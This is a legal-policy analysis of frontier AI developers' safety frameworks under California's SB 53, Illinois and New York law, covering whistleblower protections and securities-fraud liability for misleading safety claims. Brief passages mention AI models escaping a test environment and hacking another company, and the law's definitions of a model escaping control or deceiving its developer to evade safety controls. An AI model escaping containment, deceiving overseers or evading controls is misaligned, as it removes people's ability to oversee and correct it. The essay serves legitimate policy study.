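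It would have struggled to demonstrate this. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy, and the other results in the card are mixed. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it failed the hardest defense-evasion scenario and solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company.

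OpenAI also applied a more cautious standard to cybersecurity than to autonomy. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had not found evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to both, even its own reading of the framework might have required the safeguards.

If a court accepted the critics' reading, OpenAI's sincerity would not be a defense, because the duty to follow a framework has no good-faith exception. A case for a false statement would be weaker, because OpenAI disclosed the gap and its reasons in the card itself. However, Gallagher points out that the card's introduction describes OpenAI as activating the safeguards associated with the High rating, and that the admission about misalignment safeguards comes much later. The disclosure is also the best evidence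 that the safeguards were missing.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the launch appears to have become public since. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, or it may be investigating privately. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

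An OpenAI employee who reported the missing safeguards in February would have needed only reasonable cause to believe the critics' reading was correct, and OpenAI had conceded that its wording could give that impression.

### Who should pay for an ambiguous clause

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it when nothing else settles its meaning. When penalties are at stake, ambiguity instead helps the defendant, which can argue that it had no fair notice of what the law required.

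That argument is awkward for OpenAI, which wrote the rule itself. A one-sentence amendment before the launch would have removed the doubt, and OpenAI had plenty of time to make one. Its framework was almost ten months old when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

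Reading every doubtful clause against the company would probably lead some companies' lawyers to add "where appropriate" to everything. But readers can see that such wording leaves the decision to the company, and they can criticize it. An ambiguous clause, by contrast, lets a company take credit for the strict reading when it publishes the framework and rely on the lenient one when it wants to release a model.

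A reasonable compromise would be to hold a developer to the stricter plausible reading until it publishes an amendment. This would have burdened OpenAI very little if it was as confident in its position as it said. A court could still consider an honest misreading when setting the penalty. As Gallagher notes, no independent body can currently settle such a dispute before a model's release, so the company's own reading prevails when it matters most.

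### Changing the promise

A developer that finds a promise inconvenient can also change it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the justification does not have to be a good one. A false justification might violate the ban on false statements, but a developer can often truthfully say that its competitors are moving faster.

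A company can change its framework before publishing the new version. It could drop a promised test on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the new framework on March 31. An employee who checked the company's website in mid-March would wrongly conclude that the release breached the framework, although she would probably still have reasonable cause to believe it did. The company would need records showing that it made the change before the release, since an amendment should not excuse an earlier breach.

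OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to tell a change to a framework from an explanation of it. OpenAI presented the note as explaining what it had always meant. If the critics' reading was right, the note in effect announced a material change, and a revised framework was due within 30 days.

Anthropic made the best-known revision of 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026.

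The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes its more detailed plans in a separate roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". It also took on new duties, including risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside review of those reports.

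Anthropic (2026) said its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. The company also said that governments had acted slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It argued in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

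Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth much. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and it will always hurt a company that is racing its rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic violated the policy's text, but a weaker one to people who relied on the promise. Karnofsky accepted that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself.

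OpenAI has kept a similar exception. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The judgment about overall risk would be hard to challenge, but an employee could easily tell whether the company had acknowledged the change publicly.

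### Promises moved outside the legal framework

The 30-day rule probably did not apply to Anthropic's change. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If an employee had reported in January 2026 that Anthropic should pause under the old policy, the report would probably have concerned a broken voluntary promise, not a violation of SB 53.

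She could argue that the old policy counted too. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a company should not be able to avoid that definition by giving the document a different title. Anthropic could reply that the law requires it to follow only the framework it published to comply with SB 53. It anticipates her argument in a footnote to its current policy, which explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that separate documents deal with SB 53's definition. Her argument appears to be untested.

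OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. It described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while the Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets those requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework describes Tier 2 cyber capability in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High level, but its table has no safeguards column. If OpenAI repeated the GPT-5.3-Codex launch today, the clause that caused the dispute might not be legally binding.

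The ban on false statements is harder to avoid this way. A company that falsely claims to be following its voluntary policy is still making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

Bullock and Arnold's warning that penalties for breaking a policy would discourage strong policies can now be compared with what companies have done. The argument has four premises:

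1. The law penalizes a developer for breaking its framework but not for having a weak one.
2. Developers cannot predict which demanding promises they will be able to keep.
3. They therefore put weaker promises in the documents that the law enforces.
4. The public loses more from the weaker promises than it gains from enforcement.

SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their promises but doesn't require those promises to be strong. California could change this by setting minimum standards, as Newsom has proposed, and it may have some room to ask for more under the existing law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) identifies the frameworks' level of detail as one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

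Anthropic's experience with its thresholds supports the claim that developers cannot predict which promises they will be able to keep. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Legal penalties could add to the pressure. A developer bound by a strict promise might then give a dishonest test result instead of pausing, and an employee would have a false statement to report.

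The paired documents at Anthropic and OpenAI are the best evidence that companies put weaker promises where the law can enforce them. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of treating the law as an exercise in minimizing its commitments. But there are more innocent explanations. A compliance document has to use the law's definitions, and OpenAI's also serves as the public summary of its framework under the EU code of practice. SB 53's fines are too small to give companies of this size much reason to weaken their promises, although their lawyers may worry more about the lawsuits and publicity that could follow.

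Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The company had already published a separate document for SB 53, and it blamed the change on competition and slow government action, not the threat of penalties. A law that set the same minimum for every developer would address that complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, called in August 2026 for it to go further. One expert suggested that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors.

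Whether the public loses overall depends on whether companies would have kept the stronger promises without a law. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments are not encouraging, but they predate the state laws and so cannot show the effect of giving promises legal force. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks are still limited.

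Voluntary promises have sometimes changed what companies do. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this partly to evidence that an upcoming model might reach the Preparedness Framework's highest cyber threshold, even though that framework was no longer the one OpenAI named for SB 53.

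The evidence therefore supports the first three premises better than the last. Companies have written cautious documents to comply with the law but have kept their more detailed voluntary policies, so the public has not lost as much as the argument predicts. Employees may have lost more, because the specific promises they are most likely to see broken are now often in documents the law may not enforce.

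## Which employees the state laws protect, and for reports to whom

An employee who sees her company break a promise in its published framework can report it as a violation of California law, and two sections of the state's Labor Code may protect her. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a death after a model escapes its developer's control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection for employees outside the covered group who report violations of the act.

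### Two protections in California

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation. The table compares section 1107.1 with the text of section 1102.5 in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

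| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees of frontier developers | Any employee |
| What they can report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Recipients outside the company | The attorney general or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry |
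| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or any employee with that authority |
| Trade secrets | No exception | No protection for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets |
| Remedies in the text | Injunctions and legal fees | Legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, "in addition to other remedies" |

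The burden of proof is the same under both sections, and it favors the employee. She must show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report.

The California Supreme Court confirmed this test for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains. Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint company, said his manager had told him to mix the wrong shades so that the company would not have to buy back unpopular paint. He reported this, and the company later fired him, citing his poor sales. The court held that he did not have to prove the company's explanation was a pretext. That should help AI employees too, since most companies can find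 some fault in an employee's work to cite as a reason for firing them.

An employee can also report a problem to the manager who caused it. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the same court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation. Without that ruling, a company could argue that an evaluator disclosed nothing by complaining to the manager who cancelled her test. Section 1107.1 also refers to "disclosing" information, so a court would probably read it the same way.

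Section 1102.5 is broader in other ways. It protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, and employees whom the company punishes because it thinks they might report something. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes SB 53 for leaving out family members, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The criticism is fair for section 1107.1, but section 1102.5 bars companies from punishing an employee for a relative's protected report.

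### Covered employees and contractors

An evaluator who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge is a covered employee on any sensible reading. The definition is much less clear for other staff. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorized access to model weights that results in loss of property. Anyone who works on information security arguably addresses that risk, so covered employees could be a substantial share of a developer's staff. On a narrower reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks.

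The notices that SB 53 requires might help clarify who is covered. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them one every year. A company that sends individual notices has to decide which employees are covered. That decision would not bind a court, but the company would struggle to argue that someone who had received a notice was not a covered employee.

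The uncertainty matters most to an employee who is worried about a danger but can't identify a violation, because section 1102.5 will not help her if a court later decides that she was not covered.

Independent contractors have neither protection. An earlier version of SB 53 protected "employees and contractors", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that early drafts had also included board members and corporate officers, but that amendments made between September 2 and 5 narrowed the definition of who was covered. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies worried about trade secrets and about people using the protections unfairly. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

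This is a serious gap, because developers often rely on contractors to red-team their models. But some workers a developer calls contractors may legally be its employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* reminds developers of the state's "expansive definitions" of employees and joint employers. Section 1102.5 also applies to "client employers", broadly businesses that get workers through a labor contractor. A tester supplied by a staffing agency may therefore have a claim against the developer, but a freelancer with several clients probably would not.

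An employee of an outside testing company has some protection from her own employer, because section 1102.5 does not require the violation to be her employer's. But SB 53 does not stop the developer from ending its contract with the testing company, so her managers may want her to keep quiet even if they agree with her.

METR describes both protections as applying to employees based in California, so an evaluator in the same company's London office would probably have to rely on British law.

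### Choosing a recipient

Neither section lists the press as a recipient or makes an exception for emergencies. An employee who believes a release in two days could cause a catastrophe may tell the attorney general, but she could lose the protection of both sections if she tells a reporter.

Luskin (2025) asks in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The answer should make little difference, because the US attorney general is also a federal authority. It is less clear whether a member of Congress is one. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who testifies about a violation at a public body's hearing, but it might not protect one who speaks privately with a congressional aide.

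Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but section 1107.1 does not include that office among the recipients of protected reports. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation there, since the office is a government agency. But a covered employee who warns the office about a danger may have no protection if the company has broken no law.

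Trade secrets are a greater risk. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secret information. A developer could argue that an evaluator did this by sending unpublished test results to a state agency. The immunity in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act might defeat a lawsuit against her, but the act does not expressly prohibit the company from firing her. Section 1107.1 has no trade secret exception, so an employee it covers is in a stronger position. An employee who relies on section 1102.5 would be wise to disclose only what she needs to explain the violation, preferably after speaking to a lawyer.

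Covered employees may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, and SB 53 exempts their reports from public records requests. The attorney general may share a report with the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality when employees report to the state.

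### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

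A covered employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a violation or a specific and substantial danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. Suppose a colleague tells the evaluator that managers cancelled a required test, and she honestly believes him without checking the project records, which would show that the test took place. She may use the channel, but if the company identifies and fires her, a court might decide that she lacked reasonable cause.

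The company may well be able to identify her, especially if only a few people knew about the test. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying, and that the company's own lawyers could run the channel, although their duty is to the company.

If lawyers run the anonymous reporting channel, Section 1107.1 might not protect reports made through it. That section protects internal reports to a superior or to another covered employee with authority to act, and a company lawyer might be neither. Section 1102.5 would probably still protect a report of a violation, because it covers reports to any employee with authority to investigate. An employee reporting a danger that isn't a violation would be safer also telling her manager or a senior member of the safety team, though she would lose her anonymity.

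### What a dismissed employee can recover

Commentators disagree about whether employees can recover damages under SB 53. Luskin objects that the law does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. Greenberg Traurig, which advises employers, writes that covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer.

An employee who reported a violation can recover damages from her employer. The $10,000 penalty in section 1102.5 is in addition to other remedies, and section 1105, in the same chapter of the Labor Code, preserves an injured employee's right to damages. Seyfarth, another law firm that represents employers, also treats employers as liable for damages. A California workplace notice, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists reinstatement and lost wages among the possible remedies. Covered employees can also use section 1102.5, because SB 53's remedies are in addition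 to those under other state laws.

The remedy is less certain for a covered employee who reported only a danger. Section 1107.1 is in a separate chapter, so section 1105 does not apply to it directly. Section 1107.1 refers to a "civil action" and allows legal fees and injunctions, but it does not mention damages. A court would probably award them anyway, since an injunction cannot repay lost wages. The employee could also sue for wrongful discharge, as Luskin notes. Since *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California courts have allowed such suits when a dismissal violates fundamental public policy, and juries can award punitive damages. Section 1107.1 is good evidence of such a policy.

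The Institute for Law & AI contrasts the $10,000 penalty for retaliation, such as firing an employee who reports a violation, with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. The employer may also owe damages, which makes the difference less extreme, but an engineer who quickly finds a similar job may not recover much.

SB 53 excludes lost equity value from the property damage that can make a risk catastrophic. This exclusion does not apply to an employee's claim for her own shares. The San Francisco Public Press misreads it in suggesting that it prevents a whistleblower from recovering losses when the company's stock falls.

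A temporary injunction may help more than damages if an employee cannot wait for a trial, for example because she is on a work visa. Under section 1107.1, she need only show reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must consider whether denying the injunction would discourage other employees from asserting their rights, and an injunction stays in force during any appeal. But Luskin notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a company may be able to keep the rest of the dispute out of court.

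An employee can instead complain to the state Labor Commissioner, generally within one year of the retaliation. The California Department of Industrial Relations' June 2026 list, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, includes section 1102.5 among the laws the commissioner enforces but omits section 1107.1. An employee who reported only a danger may therefore have to sue.

### Illinois

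The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives covered employees protections similar to California's and extends them to reports made to the state's emergency management agency. But the act omits California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees, and it creates no private right to sue over violations.

Employees will probably rely on the Illinois Whistleblower Act instead, which lets them sue for remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. The Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger. The AI law adds a clause that forbids employers to retaliate against employees for "disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation" of that law.

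The new clause does not specify who must receive a report, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who goes to the press or the public. The rest of the section supports this reading, because the general protections for reporting violations and dangers do specify recipients. Legislators also left recipients out of another recent clause, so the omission may be deliberate. A developer could still argue that legislators did not mean to protect someone who publishes a model's security weaknesses.

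Relying on this clause would also be risky for an employee who might be wrong about the violation. The older protections apply to a "good faith belief" that the employer broke the law, but the new clause refers to disclosing a violation, so a company could argue that the violation must be real. The clause's words "in good faith" suggest otherwise, since they would add little if the employee had to be right. Still, telling a government agency would be safer than telling a newspaper.

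From January 2027, Illinois employees can report materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but there will be no breaches of the framework duty for them to report until 2028.

### New York

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections of its own. Legislators removed them before the governor signed the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, did not restore them, but it preserves employees' rights under other laws.

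The most important of those laws is section 740 of New York's Labor Law. It protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a danger of significant harm to a single person can qualify, which is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Section 740 also covers reports to Congress, while SB 53 leaves unclear whether such reports are protected. The remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

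However, unlike either California section, section 740 usually requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will not act.

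New York may therefore protect AI workers better than California does, even though none of its protections were written specifically for them. Its protection is also less vulnerable to a federal challenge to state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the RAISE Act and SB 53 could be prime targets. If the RAISE Act were invalidated, employees could no longer report breaches of it, but section 740 would still protect reports of danger.

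### Whether California's protections are an illusion

Critics argue that SB 53 protects employees far less than it appears to. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that its language "creates a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections", and Luskin called the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for government transparency, told the newspaper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage.

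Some of these criticisms go too far. Section 1107.1 does not require any harm to have happened for an employee's report to be protected. She also doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe will happen, only to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The newspaper reported that, except for predicted catastrophes, employees are protected only after someone has suffered harm. But that limit comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine which employees are covered, not what they may report.

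The high threshold is still a problem. An employee who expects a model to cause 40 deaths in one incident cannot rely on the danger provision unless she also expects enough serious injuries or property damage. She also cannot rely on it if she expects hundreds of deaths across many small incidents, because the harm must come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a risk is large enough to qualify.

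Section 1102.5 is the best answer to the critics. METR and the Institute for Law & AI both conclude that any employee in California can now report a violation of SB 53 under that section. For example, an accountant who discovers that managers cancelled a test promised in the framework can report this without predicting how many people might die.

That answer may fail if the promise appears only in a separate voluntary policy and the company has made no false statement. A covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger, but the accountant could not, so the critics are right about employees like her.

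Starting on January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, without identifying the people who made them. These summaries should be the first official evidence of how employees use the law. They do not have to include reports from anyone else, so the accountant's report might never appear in them.

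## Safety claims that mislead investors

A developer that releases a model without an outside safety test but tells investors that the test took place may be committing securities fraud. The offense is the false statement, so this can be true even if no law required the test.

Securities law covers some statements that SB 53 does not. For example, a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers could be fraud if it mattered to investors. Two federal laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, may protect an employee who reports it.

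### The elements of securities fraud

The main federal prohibition on misleading investors is Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. The rule forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, such as a share or a bond. It also forbids omitting a material fact if that makes something the speaker did say misleading.

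The SEC can sue under the rule, and so can investors who bought or sold the security. Investors have to prove more.

| Element of Rule 10b-5 | Investors must prove it | The SEC must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement | Yes | Yes |
| Materiality | Yes | Yes |
| Scienter (intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness) | Yes | Yes |
| A connection with the purchase or sale of a security | Yes | Yes |
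| Reliance on the statement | Yes, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares | No |
| Financial loss | Yes | No |
| Proof that the deception caused the loss | Yes | No |

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, as the Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). If an event may never happen, courts must weigh its probability against its likely effect on the company under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

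This test can produce low figures for AI risks, so a risk that alarms a safety researcher will not automatically be material to a shareholder. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. Suppose that, at a company worth that much, skipping a safety test raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and that the accident would wipe out a quarter of the company's value. The expected loss is about $2.1 billion, or 0.25% of the company's value, and share prices often move by more than that in a day. A court would also consider more than the expected loss, since an investor may want to know that managers are lying about their tests.

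Scienter is usually the hardest element to prove. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires investors to allege facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter when they file the case, generally before the company has to hand over any documents. Their lawyers often rely on what former employees tell them.

The SEC has an easier alternative in parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which forbid misleading statements in the offer or sale of securities even if the speaker was only negligent. Most courts do not let private investors sue under these provisions.

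Rule 10b-5 applies to any security, including shares in a private company. Theranos was private when the SEC charged it in 2018 with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its blood tests. An AI developer that sells shares to venture capital funds therefore has to tell them the truth about safety too. But these investors cannot use the presumption of reliance that applies to widely traded shares, so they have to show that the false claim influenced them.

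### Statements that are not plainly false

Few companies will publish an outright lie about a safety test. Most disputes are about statements that are partly true, express an opinion, predict the future or are too vague to check.

Suppose a developer writes in its annual report, "Independent experts tested our new model for biological risks before release." The experts did test it, but they had two days with an earlier version and told the company they could not reach a conclusion. The sentence is literally true, but it is a half-truth because it omits facts a reader needs to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

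The leading case on half-truths is *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that a United Nations agency was about to restrict. It did not discuss the restriction with investors, and its shares fell by about 41% in 2018 after it announced, among other bad news, that customers were renting less storage. The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Investors must identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. An AI developer that publishes nothing about outside testing is therefore safer under this rule than one that publishes a misleadingly incomplete account.

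"We believe our safeguards will stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon" is an opinion. The Supreme Court considered a similar statement in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still be grounds for a claim if the speaker did not believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if it is misleading because it omits facts about its basis. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is legal can expect that the company made some proper inquiry.

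The court also limited what investors can expect a company to disclose. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company does not necessarily have to mention the doubts. Similarly, if an employee at an AI company objects and her colleagues disagree, her objection alone will rarely make the company's opinion misleading. The opinion is more likely to be misleading if she ran the only relevant test, or if nobody had tested the safeguards.

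A developer's promise that "outside experts will test every flagship model we release next year" is a forward-looking statement. The 1995 act protects a listed company from private lawsuits over such a statement if the company identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. In *Quality Systems* (2017), a medical software company combined sales forecasts with claims about how many potential sales it currently had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the act did not protect the claims about the present. If the developer instead promised that outside experts would "continue" to test every flagship model, it would also be claiming that they already do, and one skipped test could make that claim false.

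The protection does not apply to SEC cases, to companies that do not yet file public reports, or to statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Courts may still consider clear warnings in those cases.

"Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is puffery. No reasonable investor would rely on it, because it cannot be proved false. *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) is a leading decision applying this principle to claims about compliance.

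### How safety and security claims have fared

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors sued its owner, Massey Energy, which had told them that safety was its first priority and published figures showing low injury rates. They alleged that the figures were too low and that Massey routinely put production ahead of safety. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

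Prosecutors also criminally charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, with securities fraud over statements the company made after the explosion, including one that it did not condone safety violations. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of that charge but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. Prosecutors had to prove fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, which is much harder than persuading a judge to let a civil case continue.

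The SEC's 2022 case against Boeing is closer to a dispute over a system card. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A month later, Boeing issued a press release that pointed to possible errors by pilots and maintenance staff and said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing had already concluded internally that a flight control system posed a safety problem and had begun redesigning it. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found only negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive investors.

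Vale, a Brazilian mining company, paid nearly $56 million in 2023 after the SEC accused it of manipulating safety audits of its dams. One of the dams had collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. The SEC relied partly on Vale's sustainability reports, a kind of document that companies often treat as publicity.

Facebook's case concerned a risk warning rather than a reassurance. Its annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to data could harm the business, as though no such access had occurred. When it filed the report, the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already materialized, even if the company does not yet know how much harm will result. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the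 appeal in November 2024 without ruling on it. Facebook had separately paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over similar statements.

Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to break into government agencies and companies, in an attack that became public in December 2020. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023, and a judge dismissed most of the case the following year. He rejected claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company praised its own security, which he considered puffery. But he allowed a fraud claim over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which said that SolarWinds used strong passwords and strictly limited who could access its systems. Internal messages suggested that its password practices and access controls were seriously deficient. SolarWinds had written the statement mainly for customers, but the judge accepted that investors could read it too.

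The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The ruling remains useful to an employee who sees a false claim in a system card or a published framework, since neither is addressed to shareholders.

Cigna, a health insurer, won its case. In 2016 the federal agency that runs Medicare barred it from enrolling new members in some of its plans for serious failures to follow the rules. Investors pointed to Cigna's earlier statements that it had compliance policies and procedures and that its employees should follow the law. The federal appeals court in New York called such statements generic and held that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

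Hewlett-Packard won a similar case in 2017. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned after an internal investigation found he had broken the company's code of conduct, partly through inaccurate expense reports. Investors argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code while he was breaking it. The Ninth Circuit said such a code is "inherently aspirational". It states what a company expects of its staff, and publishing it does not guarantee that everyone complies.

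### Why some claims survived and others failed

None of these companies lost at trial. Massey, Boeing and Vale settled, the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds, and the Facebook decision only allowed a case to proceed. The cases are better evidence of which claims a judge will take seriously than of which would ultimately succeed.

Most of the claims that survived contained something investigators could check, such as whether SolarWinds controlled access to its systems as it described. Cigna's claim to have compliance policies was probably true, even though the policies worked badly. Investors would have had a much better case if Cigna had written that an auditor had tested its compliance that year and found no serious problems.

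Massey published its "safety first" slogan alongside injury figures, and investors had good reason to care about both because regulators can close a dangerous mine. This context seems to distinguish the slogan from Hewlett-Packard's code, even though the slogan is about as vague as anything in it. A developer's general praise for its own safety could likewise become easier to challenge if it appeared next to incorrect test results.

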